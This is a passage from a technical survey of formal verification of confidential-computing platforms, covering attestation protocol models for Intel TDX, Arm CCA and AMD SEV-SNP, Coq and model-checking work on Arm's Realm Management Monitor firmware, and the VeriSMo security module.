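Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors built these models, starting in 2020 with the two attestation schemes of SGX. The older scheme, EPID, hides which processor signed a report, while Data Center Attestation Primitives lets data-centre operators run their own attestation service. TDX reuses much of SGX's attestation machinery. Intel asked researchers for feedback on TDX in August 2020, and Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer responded with a ProVerif model in *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* (2021).

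Intel had described the TDX attestation protocol only in prose, so researchers had to work out the protocol before they could model it. *SoK* (Sardar, Fossati and Frost, 2023) puts the TDX documents at about 1,500 pages, in addition to an older Intel manual of about 5,000. Even so, the documents did not specify the format of the quote, the format of the attestation key's certificate, how the processor derives the MAC key, or how Intel provisions the machine with its first keys.

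Where the documents did cover the protocol, they were not always consistent. Sardar and colleagues sorted the problems into three groups:

- Names that were ambiguous or undefined. For instance, the documents used both SEAMINFO and TEE_TCB_INFO in describing the TDX module's details.
- Missing fields. A diagram of the guest's record omitted the field that identifies the configuration chosen by the guest's owner.
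- Contradictory statements. In one case, the specification of the TDX module was inconsistent about whether a reserved field was part of a hash.

The contradiction about the hash affects step 6, where the quoting enclave recomputes hashes to catch a substituted record. A developer who followed the wrong passage could build an enclave that rejects genuine reports or leaves part of the record unchecked. Most of the other problems look clerical. Sardar and colleagues reported the errors to Intel, which began updating the documents.

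They found these errors while writing the model, before they had proved anything with ProVerif. They then used ProVerif to prove that the protocol's secrets stayed confidential and that verified quotes matched what the processor had sent. However, their model assumed that the attestation key was already in place. In 2022, they still listed the certificate chain and the enclave that certifies the attestation key as work in progress.

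### The initialisation phase and Intel's claimed TCB

*Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (published online in 2023), presents a larger model that covers both Arm CCA and Intel TDX. It divides attestation into three phases. In provisioning, the manufacturer equips the machine with keys and certificates. In initialisation, the machine prepares the keys that will sign reports. The attestation protocol comes last and runs most often, and it is the only phase that earlier work had modelled.

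In TDX, initialisation involves a further enclave from Intel, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE). The quoting enclave generates an attestation key and sends the public half to the PCE. The PCE uses a MAC to check that the request comes from an enclave on the same processor, and then signs the public key with a provisioning certification key (PCK), for which Intel has issued a certificate. The verifier's chain of trust therefore runs:

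Intel's root key → Intel's processor key → PCK → attestation key → quote

With this phase in the model, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties all failed for the TCB that Intel had claimed. The likely cause is an omission. In a white paper of 2021, Intel listed four things that a TDX guest has to trust: the TDX module, Intel's authenticated code modules (signed programs that, among other things, load the TDX module), the quoting enclave and the processor hardware. The PCE was not on the list. In a symbolic model, the attacker controls whatever lies outside the TCB, and control of the PCE means control of the PCK. The attacker can then make up an attestation key k′, certify it, and sign a report with any content:

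att(PCK) and att(public half of k′) → att(sign(PCK, public half of k′))

att(k′) and att((m, n)) → att(sign(k′, (m, n)))

The verifier accepts m and n because the chain is valid, although no platform produced them, so integrity fails. Freshness fails because the attacker can insert the current nonce, and secrecy fails because the PCK is one of the keys that should stay secret. A model that assumes the attestation key is trusted cannot reveal any of these failures.

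Sardar (2024), in a talk on *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, gave the results for TDX, and Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formal Verification of Attested TLS*, added those for Arm:

| What the model covers | Integrity | Freshness | Secrecy of keys | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX with Intel's claimed TCB | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
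| TDX with the researchers' proposed TCB | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, evidence about the platform | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, evidence about the realm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The researchers reported the problem, and Intel revised the figure showing the trust boundary in a new edition of the white paper in February 2023. The result showed that users had to trust more than Intel had told them, not that an outsider could break into a TDX machine. Intel replaced the previous edition at the same web address, so a returning reader had no way to see that the claim had changed. Sardar complained to Intel about this practice, first privately and then, in June 2023, in public.

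Arm CCA splits its evidence into two signed statements. A hardware security component signs the platform statement, which includes the public half of a second key. The RMM, the firmware that manages realms, uses the private half to sign the realm statement. The verifier's nonce goes into the realm statement, which probably explains why the platform statement fails the freshness test. The platform statement has a valid signature but nothing to show that the hardware made it for the current request. The ProVerif analysis assumes that the verifier already has the right public key for the platform, and that the hardware component can pass the second key to the RMM over a secure channel.

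The last column of the table covers identity. (In their earlier TDX work, Sardar and colleagues used "authentication" to mean that a quote matches what the processor sent, which the table counts as integrity.) An attestation report can show that some genuine machine is running the measured software, but not that the verifier is talking to the particular guest it meant to reach. Deployments need another protocol for that, such as TLS or, for GPUs, a device protocol called SPDM. Combining attestation with TLS creates its own problems, which Sardar (2026) continues to study, using CCA and TDX as example platforms.

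### AMD's interface and guests that move

An SEV-SNP guest can request reports and keys any number of times. The hypervisor can have the guest's encrypted pages written to disk and reloaded, and live migration can move the running guest to another machine. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) modelled guest launch, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and live migration together. They asked whether an attacker could put the system in an undesirable state by using the interface's commands in an unexpected order.

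They used the Tamarin prover because it supports loops and changing state, while Sardar and colleagues had preferred ProVerif for its speed and automation. A Tamarin model consists of facts about the current state and rules that replace facts with others. A simplified version of the rule for requesting a report is:

Running(guest, key, i), In(d) → Waiting(guest, key, i), Out(encrypt(key, i, (request, d)))

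Here d is the data that the report should include, and i is a message counter. The rule uses up the fact that the guest is running, so the guest cannot send a second request until another rule restores that fact. The model's 43 rules describe the guest, its owner, AMD's firmware and the migration agent, which is a separate protected guest that moves other guests between machines. Paradžik and colleagues worked from AMD's specification of September 2023 and consulted available implementations where it was unclear. They also wrote their own security properties, because AMD had not defined any for the interface.

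The attacker in this model controls the hypervisor and the network and can launch any number of guests. Additional rules let the attacker obtain secrets, including a chip's root secret and AMD's own signing keys. The theorems state which of these compromises would break a guarantee. For example, a key that a guest derives from a secret supplied by the migration agent remains confidential unless the attacker has obtained one of five specified keys.

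Tamarin took about six hours to analyze all 114 properties. Of these, 42 concern security, and most of the others either check that the model can do what it should or help Tamarin with harder proofs. Paradžik and colleagues proved all but five of the security properties, including every one about secrecy and freshness.

Much of the effort went into checking that the guest and the firmware never encrypt two different messages with the same key and counter value, which would make their cipher insecure. A hypervisor that could restore an old copy of a guest from disk would also restore the old counter. To prevent this, the firmware keeps a tag computed from the guest's saved state and checks it when the guest returns. Paradžik and colleagues proved that honest participants never repeat a combination of key and counter, however often the hypervisor swaps the guest. When they removed the check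 from the model, Tamarin found the rollback attack, so the check is necessary.

The five failures all concern guests whose policy permits migration. The key that protects messages between guest and firmware moves with the guest, and nothing in a message ties it to a particular machine. This permits the following sequence:

1. A guest on machine A encrypts a request for an attestation report.
2. Before the firmware on A answers, the hypervisor swaps the guest out, and the migration agent moves it to machine B.
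3. The attacker delivers the old request to the firmware on B.
4. The firmware on B accepts the request and signs a report with B's chip identifier and firmware version.

The owner concludes that the guest was running on B when it asked for the report, but it was running on A. In terms of events, with c for the chip, this property fails:

if accepted(m, n, c) occurs, then requested(m, n, c) occurred earlier

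Paradžik and colleagues proved a weaker version:

if accepted(m, n, c) occurs, then requested(m, n, c′) occurred earlier for some chip c′

The other failures are similar. Firmware on one machine accepts a request the guest sent while running on another, or a guest that has just moved accepts a reply from the machine it left. Both can happen with reports and with derived keys.

The confusion matters most if machine A runs old firmware with a known flaw, because a dishonest provider could run the guest there and show the guest's owner reports from an up-to-date machine B. The provider could achieve the same thing more simply by moving the guest to B just before it requests a report and back to A afterwards. Every field in that report would be correct when the firmware signed it. Tying messages to machines would not prevent this, because the request and the report both come from B.

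Paradžik and colleagues considered giving each guest a new message key after every migration. This would repair the five failed properties, but the firmware would have to change pages inside the guest, and they did not see how to do that without a reboot. They recommended instead that the migration agent enforce a policy on firmware versions. In their model, checking that both machines run the same version prevents the back-and-forth attack. AMD's specification makes the agent responsible for migration policy but does not describe that policy.

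The corresponding properties hold for guests whose policy forbids migration. The attestation report includes this policy, so a relying party can avoid the problem by rejecting any guest that permits migration. The provider can then no longer move the guest without interrupting it.

Nobody had carried out these attacks on real hardware when the paper appeared, and open-source hypervisors did not yet fully support migration of SEV-SNP guests. Paradžik and colleagues disclosed their findings to AMD and did not claim any direct effect on deployed systems.

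### The limits of hand-written models

The repository for the CCA and TDX models, CCC-Attestation's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Confidential Computing*, lists as limitations that the models assume perfect cryptography and omit side channels. The models therefore do not cover attacks like Foreshadow. A rule that gives the attacker a stolen key can show what would follow from the theft, but not whether the hardware permits it.

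These models also do not capture implementation errors. In a joint review with Microsoft, Intel examined 29 possible lines of attack on TDX, covering most of its code and specifications, and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them broke TDX's basic guarantee to guests by letting an attacker either forge attestation data or completely take over the TDX module.

Researchers also write the models by hand from prose documents, which they can misread or oversimplify. The SEV-SNP model allows each guest at most two migrations and omits firmware updates, memory encryption and the reverse map table, so it would miss any attack that depends on something it leaves out. Existing models can contain mistakes that survive for years. Sardar and colleagues compared a published ProVerif model of TLS 1.3 with the standard and reported three major issues in its key derivation. *Cerisier* (2026), which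 presents a logic for verifying programs that use attestation, describes a similar case. Nunes and colleagues had verified the hardware and software of VRASED, an attestation system, and Bognar and colleagues later found several errors in the verification approach.

The main argument for formal models is that they find errors that ordinary review misses, and the record supports this, within limits. An incomplete account of the TCB remained in Intel's public white paper until researchers modelled the initialisation phase. Paradžik and colleagues write that they did not expect the five properties to fail and found the failures purely through formal analysis. These results are errors in designs and in vendors' descriptions of them, and none is a demonstrated attack on a running server. However, a remote user has little other information for deciding which components to trust. Intel has since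 used the TDX model to verify a design that gives TDX guests a virtual security chip.

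## Proofs about Arm's confidential-computing firmware (from 2022)

The protocol models of Arm CCA assume that the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) keeps the machine's operator out of a realm, Arm's name for a confidential VM. Whether it does depends mostly on firmware, because Arm kept the new hardware simple and left the rest to a few thousand lines of C and assembly. Researchers can read and verify this code, which they cannot do with a processor's microcode. Researchers at Columbia University worked with Arm on one proof about the firmware, and Arm also ran its own verification programme. Both efforts began with prototypes, before any chip with CCA was available.

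### Four worlds

Arm processors have four privilege levels. Applications run at EL0, operating-system kernels at EL1, hypervisors at EL2 and a small monitor at EL3. More privileged software normally controls everything below it, which is exactly what a realm's owner wants to prevent. CCA therefore adds a second division that cuts across the levels. All software runs in one of four worlds, and each 4 KB page of physical memory, which Arm calls a granule, belongs to one world at a time:

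- The non-secure world holds ordinary operating systems and the host's hypervisor.
- The secure world holds the platform's own security services, as it did in TrustZone.
- The realm world holds the realms, with the RMM above them at EL2.
- The root world holds the EL3 monitor, which switches the processor between the other three.

The granule protection table records which world each page belongs to. The hardware consults it on every memory access, including accesses by devices, and applies these rules:

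| Software running in | Non-secure page | Secure page | Realm page | Root page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-secure world | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Secure world | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Realm world | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Root world | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the EL3 monitor can change the table. The table distinguishes worlds but not individual realms, so it cannot stop one realm from reading another's memory. The RMM prevents this with page tables. A guest operating system uses addresses that it treats as physical, and a further page table translates them into real physical addresses. The hypervisor maintains this page table on an ordinary machine, but the RMM maintains it for realms.

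AMD's SEV-SNP leaves the second table to the hypervisor and checks each access against the reverse map table. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that Arm chose a different design because a hardware table of owners would need a lot of information about every page. Managing that table would also take either more privileged software or instructions so complex that they would almost certainly need microcode, which Arm's architecture does not use. The drawback of Arm's choice is that a mistake in the RMM or the monitor can expose every realm on the machine. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024), a presentation from Arm, lists the CCA hardware, the realm's own operating system, the RMM and the monitor as what a realm trusts, and leaves out the hypervisor and the secure world.

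The RMM can be small because the hypervisor still schedules realms, emulates devices and sets how much memory each realm gets. The RMM only checks that each request is safe, then carries it out or returns an error.

### Giving a page to a realm

Suppose the hypervisor wants to give page p to realm g, which will see it at address a. In the 2022 prototype this takes three commands:

1. The hypervisor calls Granule.Delegate on p. The call enters the monitor, which switches the processor to the RMM.
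2. The RMM looks up p in a table of its own, the granule status table, which records what every page is for. If the hypervisor has already delegated p, the RMM returns an error.
3. The RMM asks the monitor to move p. The monitor checks that p belongs to the non-secure world and changes its entry in the granule protection table to "realm". From this point the hardware blocks the hypervisor from p.
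4. The RMM records p as delegated.
5. The hypervisor calls Data.CreateUnknown, which marks p as a data page, and then RTT.MapProtected, which enters p in g's page table at address a.

Before a realm starts, the hypervisor can use a different command that also copies initial contents into p. The RMM then adds a hash of the contents and the address to the realm's measurement. Once the realm is active, the measurement is fixed, and the hypervisor can add pages only at unused addresses and cannot choose their contents.

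The hypervisor can take p back at any time without the realm's permission, but the RMM overwrites p with zeros before returning it. If the realm uses address a again, a fault stops it, and the hypervisor cannot put another page there without the realm's permission. CCA's guarantees therefore cover confidentiality and integrity but not availability.

### The layers of the proof

Li and colleagues verified an early prototype of the RMM and the EL3 monitor in Coq, a proof assistant. People write the proof in Coq's language and a comparatively small program checks every step. The proof has 45 layers. Each layer introduces a few functions, specifies what they do, and proves that the code refines the specification. Proofs in higher layers then use the specification and ignore the code. The result is a chain of refinements:

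firmware code ⊑ layer 1 ⊑ layer 2 ⊑ … ⊑ top-level specification

Step 3 above shows how the lower layers work. The first proof covers the monitor's C function that writes an entry in the granule protection table, the second covers the assembly routine that receives the RMM's request and calls this function, and the third covers the C function in the RMM that makes the request. In the layers above these, the whole exchange between the RMM and the monitor is a single operation that changes p's entry or returns an error. The proof artifact, VeriGu's *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, shows the remaining layers in ascending order: those for entering and leaving realms, nine for page tables, and finally the handler that receives every call from the hypervisor.

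The firmware's C and assembly code call each other, so the proof has to account for which processor registers the compiled C code uses. The compiler chooses these registers, and the C source doesn't specify them. Suppose an assembly routine sets register x5 to zero and calls a C function, which calls a second assembly routine that writes x5 to memory. Simply joining the three specifications implies that the second routine writes zero. But the compiled C function may have put a secret in x5 before calling the second routine, which would then write the secret to memory.

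Li and colleagues handle this with Arm's published calling convention, which specifies the registers that carry arguments and results and the ones a function must restore. After a call to C, the proof marks every other register "unknown". Assembly code may overwrite an unknown register but may not depend on its value, and no unknown value may remain when the firmware returns to untrusted software. The prototype failed this last requirement because neither the RMM nor the monitor cleared certain registers before returning to the hypervisor. Parts of a realm's saved state could have leaked as a result.

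### Many cores at once

Unlike Komodo, the RMM has to serve several cores at once, and two of them may be changing the same realm's page table.

That table is a four-level tree. To reach an entry at the bottom, a core locks the top table T₀, reads it to find T₁, locks T₁, and only then unlocks T₀. It continues this way down to T₃. This method, called hand-over-hand locking, lets one core work near the bottom while another starts at the top, but it also allows other cores' operations to fall between any two steps. No earlier project had verified hand-over-hand locking in a real system.

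The proof follows one core and represents all the others by the events they produce. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ stand for whatever other cores do in the gaps. In simplified form, the first part of a walk down the tree is:

E₀, lock T₀, E₁, read T₀, E₂, lock T₁, unlock T₀

Once this core holds the lock on T₀, nothing that another core does can involve T₀. The events in E₁ would therefore have had the same effect if they had happened before the lock. The same reasoning lets E₂ move forward, which gives:

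E₀, E₁, E₂, (lock T₀, read T₀, lock T₁, unlock T₀)

Nothing now interrupts the steps in brackets, so they can be treated as one step, "walk to level 1", in the next layer. Repeating the argument for T₂ and T₃ turns every page-table command into a single uninterrupted operation. The proof does not depend on the contents of E₀, E₁ and E₂, so it holds for every possible interleaving.

It is then fairly easy to show that no page appears twice. RTT.MapProtected fills only an empty entry, and a page's status changes when the RMM puts it to use, so for any two page-table entries x and y that are not empty:

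if x and y point to the same page, then x = y

Without this property, a hypervisor could map one page into two realms, or twice into the same realm.

The argument assumes that each core carries out its instructions in program order. Real Arm processors may reorder memory accesses in ways that are visible to other cores. Most of the RMM is safe from this because locks protect its shared data. One exception is the list of a realm's virtual processors. To destroy a virtual processor, the RMM first clears its slot in the list and then reduces a counter. To destroy the realm, another core checks that the counter is zero and then reuses the list's memory. If the hardware reduces the counter before it clears the slot, the second core can reuse the memory before the list is empty. The prototype had this bug, which can be fixed with a memory barrier, an instruction that enforces the order.

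Li and colleagues accounted for reordered memory without redoing the whole proof. They identified six conditions under which reordering makes no difference and proved that the firmware meets them. One condition is that other cores never see a half-finished set of page-table changes. The prototype meets this condition trivially because the RMM never writes more than one page-table entry while it holds the locks.

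### An ideal machine to compare with

A refinement proof shows only that the firmware meets its specification, which may itself be wrong, and the top-level specification runs to about 1,100 lines. Komodo addressed this problem by proving noninterference. Strict noninterference does not fit CCA, because it forbids the hypervisor from changing a realm's memory. CCA allows the hypervisor to take a page from a realm and overwrite it, although the realm can never read the changed data.

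Instead, Li and colleagues described an imaginary machine that is secure by construction. Each realm on it has private memory, and each of its virtual processors has private registers, that no other software can reach at all. Six rules say when data may cross the boundary:

- A realm can take its initial contents from a buffer that nobody can change after the realm starts.
- A realm can read and write shared memory at addresses outside its protected range.
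- When a realm stops and the RMM takes over, certain system registers become visible.
- Three further rules release specific general-purpose registers, for example the seven that carry the arguments of a call to the hypervisor.

The security theorem states that the real system behaves like the ideal one. Let s be a state of the real system, t a state of the ideal machine, and R(s, t) a relation that matches their contents. R holds when the machine boots. For every step by the RMM, the hypervisor or any realm:

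if R(s, t) and s → s′, then some t′ exists with t → t′ and R(s′, t′)

Whenever R holds, software that reads memory or a register gets the same data on both machines. Since nobody on the ideal machine can read or change a realm's private data except through the six rules, nobody on the real machine can either.

For page p from the earlier example, R requires that:

real(p) = ideal(g, a)

Here real(p) is the content of physical page p, and ideal(g, a) is the content of g's private memory at address a, once g has initialised it. The proof covers each component that might break this equation. The hypervisor cannot access p because every delegated page has a "realm" entry in the granule protection table. The RMM never reads or writes the contents of data pages in use. Another realm cannot access p because each data page belongs to exactly one pair (g, a). If g itself writes to a, both sides of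 the equation change in the same way.

The proof allows the hypervisor to issue any sequence of commands and to change non-secure memory at any time, even while the RMM is reading it, so each such read may return any value. The proof therefore needs no separate model of the hypervisor.

This part of the work exposed another fault in the prototype, which let the hypervisor create two data pages for the same address in a realm. The hypervisor could then have used the RMM to unmap one page and map the other, which would have changed the realm's data without the realm writing anything.

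The ideal machine takes about 200 lines of Coq, and Li and colleagues say readers need to trust only these lines. If the top-level specification allowed a leak, the comparison with the ideal machine would fail. This is an advance on Komodo, whose users had to trust 4,446 lines of specification. However, the 200 lines exclude the 1,400-line processor model, which must also be correct for the theorem to apply to a chip.

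### What the theorem covers, and its cost

The prototype RMM has about 3,200 lines of C and 300 of assembly. The parts of the monitor used at runtime add 100 lines of C and 700 of assembly. The proof covers all of this code except about 600 lines of assembly that initialise the firmware. It also excludes the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation, so it does not show that the RMM computes or signs a report correctly. Because the proof is about C source code, it relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly.

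The Coq files come to 20,600 lines, or between five and six for each verified line of firmware. They divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the Coq development | Lines |
|---|---|
| Model of the processor | 1,400 |
| Proof of the locks | 1,700 |
| Monitor: specifications and refinement proofs | 1,100 |
| RMM: specifications of the layers | 4,400 |
| RMM: refinement proofs | 6,100 |
| Top-level specification | 1,100 |
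| Conditions for reordered memory | 1,200 |
| Ideal machine | 200 |
| Comparison with the ideal machine | 3,400 |

According to Evarts (2022), in *New Computing Architecture Protects Sensitive Private Data*, the Columbia researchers had worked with Arm for two years when they presented the result. Arm's developers confirmed the bugs and used the findings to improve the firmware. The refinement proofs also revealed incorrect boundary checks and code that released locks it did not hold. After a realm stopped, the RMM read a page it shared with the hypervisor, but did not check that the page was still non-secure. If another core had delegated the page in the meantime, the hardware would have raised a fault inside the RMM, and the hypervisor might have been able to crash the RMM.

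To test performance, the team ran the firmware on an Arm development board that predates CCA. The board has no granule protection table, so it could only imitate the overhead of realms without protecting anything. A round trip from a realm to the hypervisor took 1,865 nanoseconds, compared with 362 from an ordinary virtual machine, because it passes through the RMM and the monitor in both directions. Most applications ran less than 8% slower than in an ordinary virtual machine, but the database MongoDB, which does a lot of input and output, ran 18% slower. Li and colleagues expected real CCA hardware to do better on such workloads.

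The proof assumes an attacker without physical access to the machine, so it covers what an operator can do through software but not attacks that involve attaching equipment to the server's memory. The threat model excludes cold-boot attacks, probes on a running memory bus, the replay of old memory contents, side channels and deliberately induced hardware errors.

### Arm's own programme

Such a proof fits one version of the code, so someone has to adapt it when programmers change the firmware. Evarts reports that the Columbia team was still working on ways to do this quickly. Arm's engineers needed methods that could keep up with changes to both the RMM and its specification. *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) describes a combination of interactive theorem proving, model checking and concurrency-aware testing.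 Arm's product teams adopted all three methods.

The theorem proving applies to the specification, which Arm publishes as a PDF. For each command the document lists the inputs and outputs, the conditions under which the command fails, what must be true after it succeeds, and its footprint, meaning the parts of the state it may change. Vafeiadi Bila describes how engineers translate this by hand into HOL4, another proof assistant. In simplified form, the success case of delegating page p reads:

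if no error condition holds for p, then afterwards state(p) = DELEGATED and gpt(p) = REALM, and nothing changes outside the result register and p

The gpt function gives p's entry in the granule protection table. Translating by hand is slow, but it makes the translator notice when a passage is ambiguous, a definition is missing or a condition can never hold. The team also wrote an executable version of the specification, covering 22 commands from the hypervisor, and proved that it agrees with the translated text. They used it to take a realm from creation to destruction.

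They then proved that every command preserves an invariant, a property that holds in every state the system can reach. The invariant includes the requirements that each data page appears only once in a realm's protected addresses and that only the page's owner can reach it. Because these proofs are about the document, they can reveal that code that correctly follows it would still be insecure, but they cannot reveal an error in the C code.

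Arm checks the code with CBMC, a bounded model checker. CBMC works much like Serval, but on C source instead of machine code. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a stated property. Arm generates a small test program, or harness, for each command from a machine-readable version of the specification. The harness starts from an arbitrary state with arbitrary inputs, runs the command once, and asserts the conditions the specification lists. Arm's engineers confirmed and fixed several violations that CBMC found.

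A harness runs one command from start to finish, so it cannot expose errors that arise when two cores interfere with each other. Fox and colleagues look for those errors with concurrency-aware testing. This testing examines only some of the possible interleavings, so it gives weaker assurance than the Columbia proof, which covers all of them for the version it verified.

### What a second tool caught

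Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, asked whether CBMC was enough. They ran a different bounded model checker, ESBMC, on Arm's harnesses for eight commands and compared the results. For five commands, the tools reported the same number of failed assertions. For the other three, ESBMC reported more:

| Command | Failures with ESBMC | Failures with CBMC |
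|---|---|---|
| Activate a realm | 3 | 0 |
| Destroy a realm | 17 | 1 |
| Destroy a data page | At least 26 | 22 |

The difference is 23 violations, but not necessarily 23 bugs. ESBMC's output for a single failure can run to thousands of program states, and Wu and colleagues had confirmed only one cause when they published, in the code for destroying a realm. The RMM sometimes uses one variable for either a pointer or an error code, and treats the highest 4,095 values as errors. If an object's address falls in that range, the code treats a valid pointer as an error and an assertion fails. CBMC missed this case because of a mistake in its memory model, which one of its developers confirmed. Arm's engineers had already written a fix for the RMM when the experiment took place.

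Wu and colleagues write that this problem can affect other assertions in the same harness, so many of the 16 extra failures there may have the same cause. ESBMC also rejected a piece of RMM code that was invalid C under its compiler's rules but that CBMC's more lenient parser had accepted.

An assertion that CBMC reports as holding can still fail if the tool's model of memory is wrong. A Coq proof carries less of this risk because a small checker verifies every step, but CBMC can recheck changed code automatically. When ESBMC searched for all violations at once, it took minutes for most commands, while CBMC usually took seconds. ESBMC exceeded the 5,000-second time limit on another command, which maps non-secure memory into a realm.

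### TF-RMM

The firmware has since become an open-source project called TF-RMM, with maintainers from Arm and NVIDIA. Li, Li and colleagues note in *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* that the code has kept changing since the proof. Anyone can recheck the Coq files in the 2022 artifact in a few hours, but the artifact omits the prototype's source code because of licence terms.

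The current code does much more than the prototype. TF-RMM's *Change-log and Release notes* list support for assigning devices to realms, dividing a realm into isolated "planes", and encrypting different realms' memory under different keys. Version 0.9.0 (2026) also adds live activation, which replaces the firmware on a running machine, and commands that delegate or map a range of pages in one call. Some of these features affect the old proof directly. The induction behind the security theorem starts when the machine boots, and live activation adds another starting point. A command that maps many pages may also write several page-table entries under one lock, in which case the condition that held trivially in 2022 would need a real proof.

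The release notes for version 0.9.0 list three fixed bugs of the kinds that the Columbia proof ruled out in the prototype. In the code for planes, a copy-and-paste error leaked a realm's timer to the host, and an off-by-one error allowed out-of-bounds access to an array of contexts. The library that manages the RMM's own address translation was missing memory barriers.

Several automatic checks now run on TF-RMM, including unit tests, static analysis and compiler options that detect undefined behaviour. The build system also supports model checking with CBMC, but according to TF-RMM's *CBMC* documentation, only some of the commands have a harness, and CBMC still reports errors for some of those. The project stores the expected results in a file so developers can see when a change makes them worse.

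In 2026 the project added fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the RMM long series of partly random commands and watches for crashes. Ismayilov (2026), in *Fuzzing TF-RMM with AFL++*, explains that this approach suits the RMM because its response to a command depends on earlier commands. So far the fuzzing covers only the hypervisor's interface. The automated runs last five minutes and use a simulated platform that does not reproduce the hardware accurately. Ismayilov also warns that changes to the specification break the fuzzing.

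In February 2026, Mathew (2026), a maintainer, announced in *RMMv2.0 implementation plan for TF-RMM* that version 2.0 of the specification changes nearly all the commands a hypervisor uses, while those that realms use remain compatible. Mathew also wrote that the project did not expect the version 1 interface to go into production. The Columbia proof and the HOL4 work that Vafeiadi Bila describes both predate version 2.0.

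### Islet

Islet is an independent implementation of the RMM, written in Rust and intended mainly for phones and other user devices. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors that C permits. The developers also use Kani, a model checker for Rust, with harnesses modelled on TF-RMM's, so that both programs are checked against the same conditions from Arm's specification.

Islet's documentation lists seven commands that Kani can check. They include the commands for delegating a page and taking it back, which correspond to steps 1 to 4 of the earlier example. None of the seven puts a page into a realm's page table, so the checks do not cover the faults that would let two realms share memory.

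The verified program also differs from the one that runs. Islet normally keeps its granule status table in a structure that saves memory, but this made the formulas too large for Kani, so the developers added a simpler array-based version that they can select when building for verification. They also keep separate versions of the main loop and the interface to the EL3 monitor for verification and execution. Removing duplicate data structures simplified both the verified program and the one users run. Altogether, the changes added or deleted 2,829 lines.

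### Shipping hardware

Server processors with CCA have begun to appear. heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200* reports that Microsoft's Cobalt 200 integrates CCA functions. Arm writes that Microsoft opened a preview of virtual machines on the chip in June 2026 and soon had racks running in more than 25 data centres. This does not show that customers can already rent realms there.

No published proof covers firmware that an Arm CCA machine is known to run. The Columbia theorem applies to a prototype from 2022, and the checks on TF-RMM cover part of a program that is still changing. A manufacturer can also write its own RMM that follows the specification. The platform part of a CCA attestation report identifies the firmware, so a relying party could insist on a verified build if someone produced one. For now, the relying party can use a matching measurement to confirm which RMM the machine loaded,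 but confidence that this RMM isolates realms has to come from testing, partial model checking and the proof of an earlier design.

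## Proofs for AMD, Intel and RISC-V platforms (from 2023)

AI servers with confidential GPUs mostly use AMD or Intel processors, so their users depend on SEV-SNP or TDX rather than on Arm's firmware. Weerasena and colleagues explain that Intel puts the rules for isolating guests into one piece of firmware, the TDX Module, whereas AMD spreads them over memory encryption, the reverse map table and the security processor. Intel publishes the module's source code, and several groups have run verification tools on it. The most detailed proof for AMD machines concerns software that runs inside the guest.

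### VeriSMo

A confidential VM cannot rely on security services from a hypervisor it distrusts. SEV-SNP therefore divides each VM into four privilege levels, so that a small security module can run at level 0, the highest, and protect the guest operating system from there. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSMo*, describe such a module, which they wrote in Rust and verified with Verus, a proof tool for Rust. The guest operating system runs at level 3 and can ask the module to:

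- start further processor cores
- share a memory page with the hypervisor, or make it private again
- lock the kernel, so that no new code can run with kernel privileges
- add a hash to a running measurement and produce a report on it
- encrypt data under a key derived from that measurement

The running measurement can include files that the guest loads after booting, which the launch measurement omits. The security processor signs the part of the report that identifies VeriSMo, and VeriSMo attests to the rest.

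In the proof, both the hypervisor and the guest operating system are untrusted. The hypervisor can interrupt VeriSMo at any moment and change the page tables or the reverse map table before VeriSMo resumes. This makes it unsafe to use the normal assumption that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the proof into two layers.

The first layer is a model of the machine's registers, memory, page tables and reverse map table. VeriSMo, the guest operating system and the hypervisor can all change this state. Each operation represents one machine instruction, so the other two can act between any two of VeriSMo's instructions. They may perform any operation, while VeriSMo has to meet a precondition for each of its own. Let Ψ be the state of the machine and I an invariant that describes valid states. Zhou and colleagues proved for every operation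 by any party:

if I(Ψ) and Ψ → Ψ′, then I(Ψ′)

They then proved integrity and confidentiality for valid states. For integrity, let read(Ψ, a) be the value VeriSMo gets from its private address a. If the hypervisor and the guest operating system turn Ψ into Ψ′ by any series of operations, and both reads succeed, then:

read(Ψ, a) = read(Ψ′, a)

Confidentiality means that if VeriSMo stores a secret at address a and another party reads from an address that maps to the same physical memory, the read either fails or returns only ciphertext.

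The integrity proof depends on the reverse map table. Once VeriSMo has validated a page, the page's guest address maps either to the same physical page or, if the hypervisor interferes, to no page. This would fail if VeriSMo validated one guest address twice, because the hypervisor could then switch the address between two valid pages. The precondition for the validation instruction rules out a second validation.

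The second layer, which covers the Rust code, can treat private memory as ordinary memory because the first layer has shown that a read returns the right value or fails. But VeriSMo runs on several cores, which must not interfere with each other. For each piece of memory, the proof uses a permission that records the address, the expected value and the page's attributes. Permissions exist only during verification, not in the compiled code. Rust's ownership rules prevent the code from copying a permission, so two cores cannot hold the same one. A core that takes a lock receives the permission for the memory the lock protects and must return it when releasing the lock. For memory shared with the hypervisor, the proof assumes that a read can return any value.

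### What the proof establishes

Zhou and colleagues use these permissions to prove memory safety. Every access needs the matching permission, including the low-level operations that Rust's compiler cannot check, such as changing a page table.

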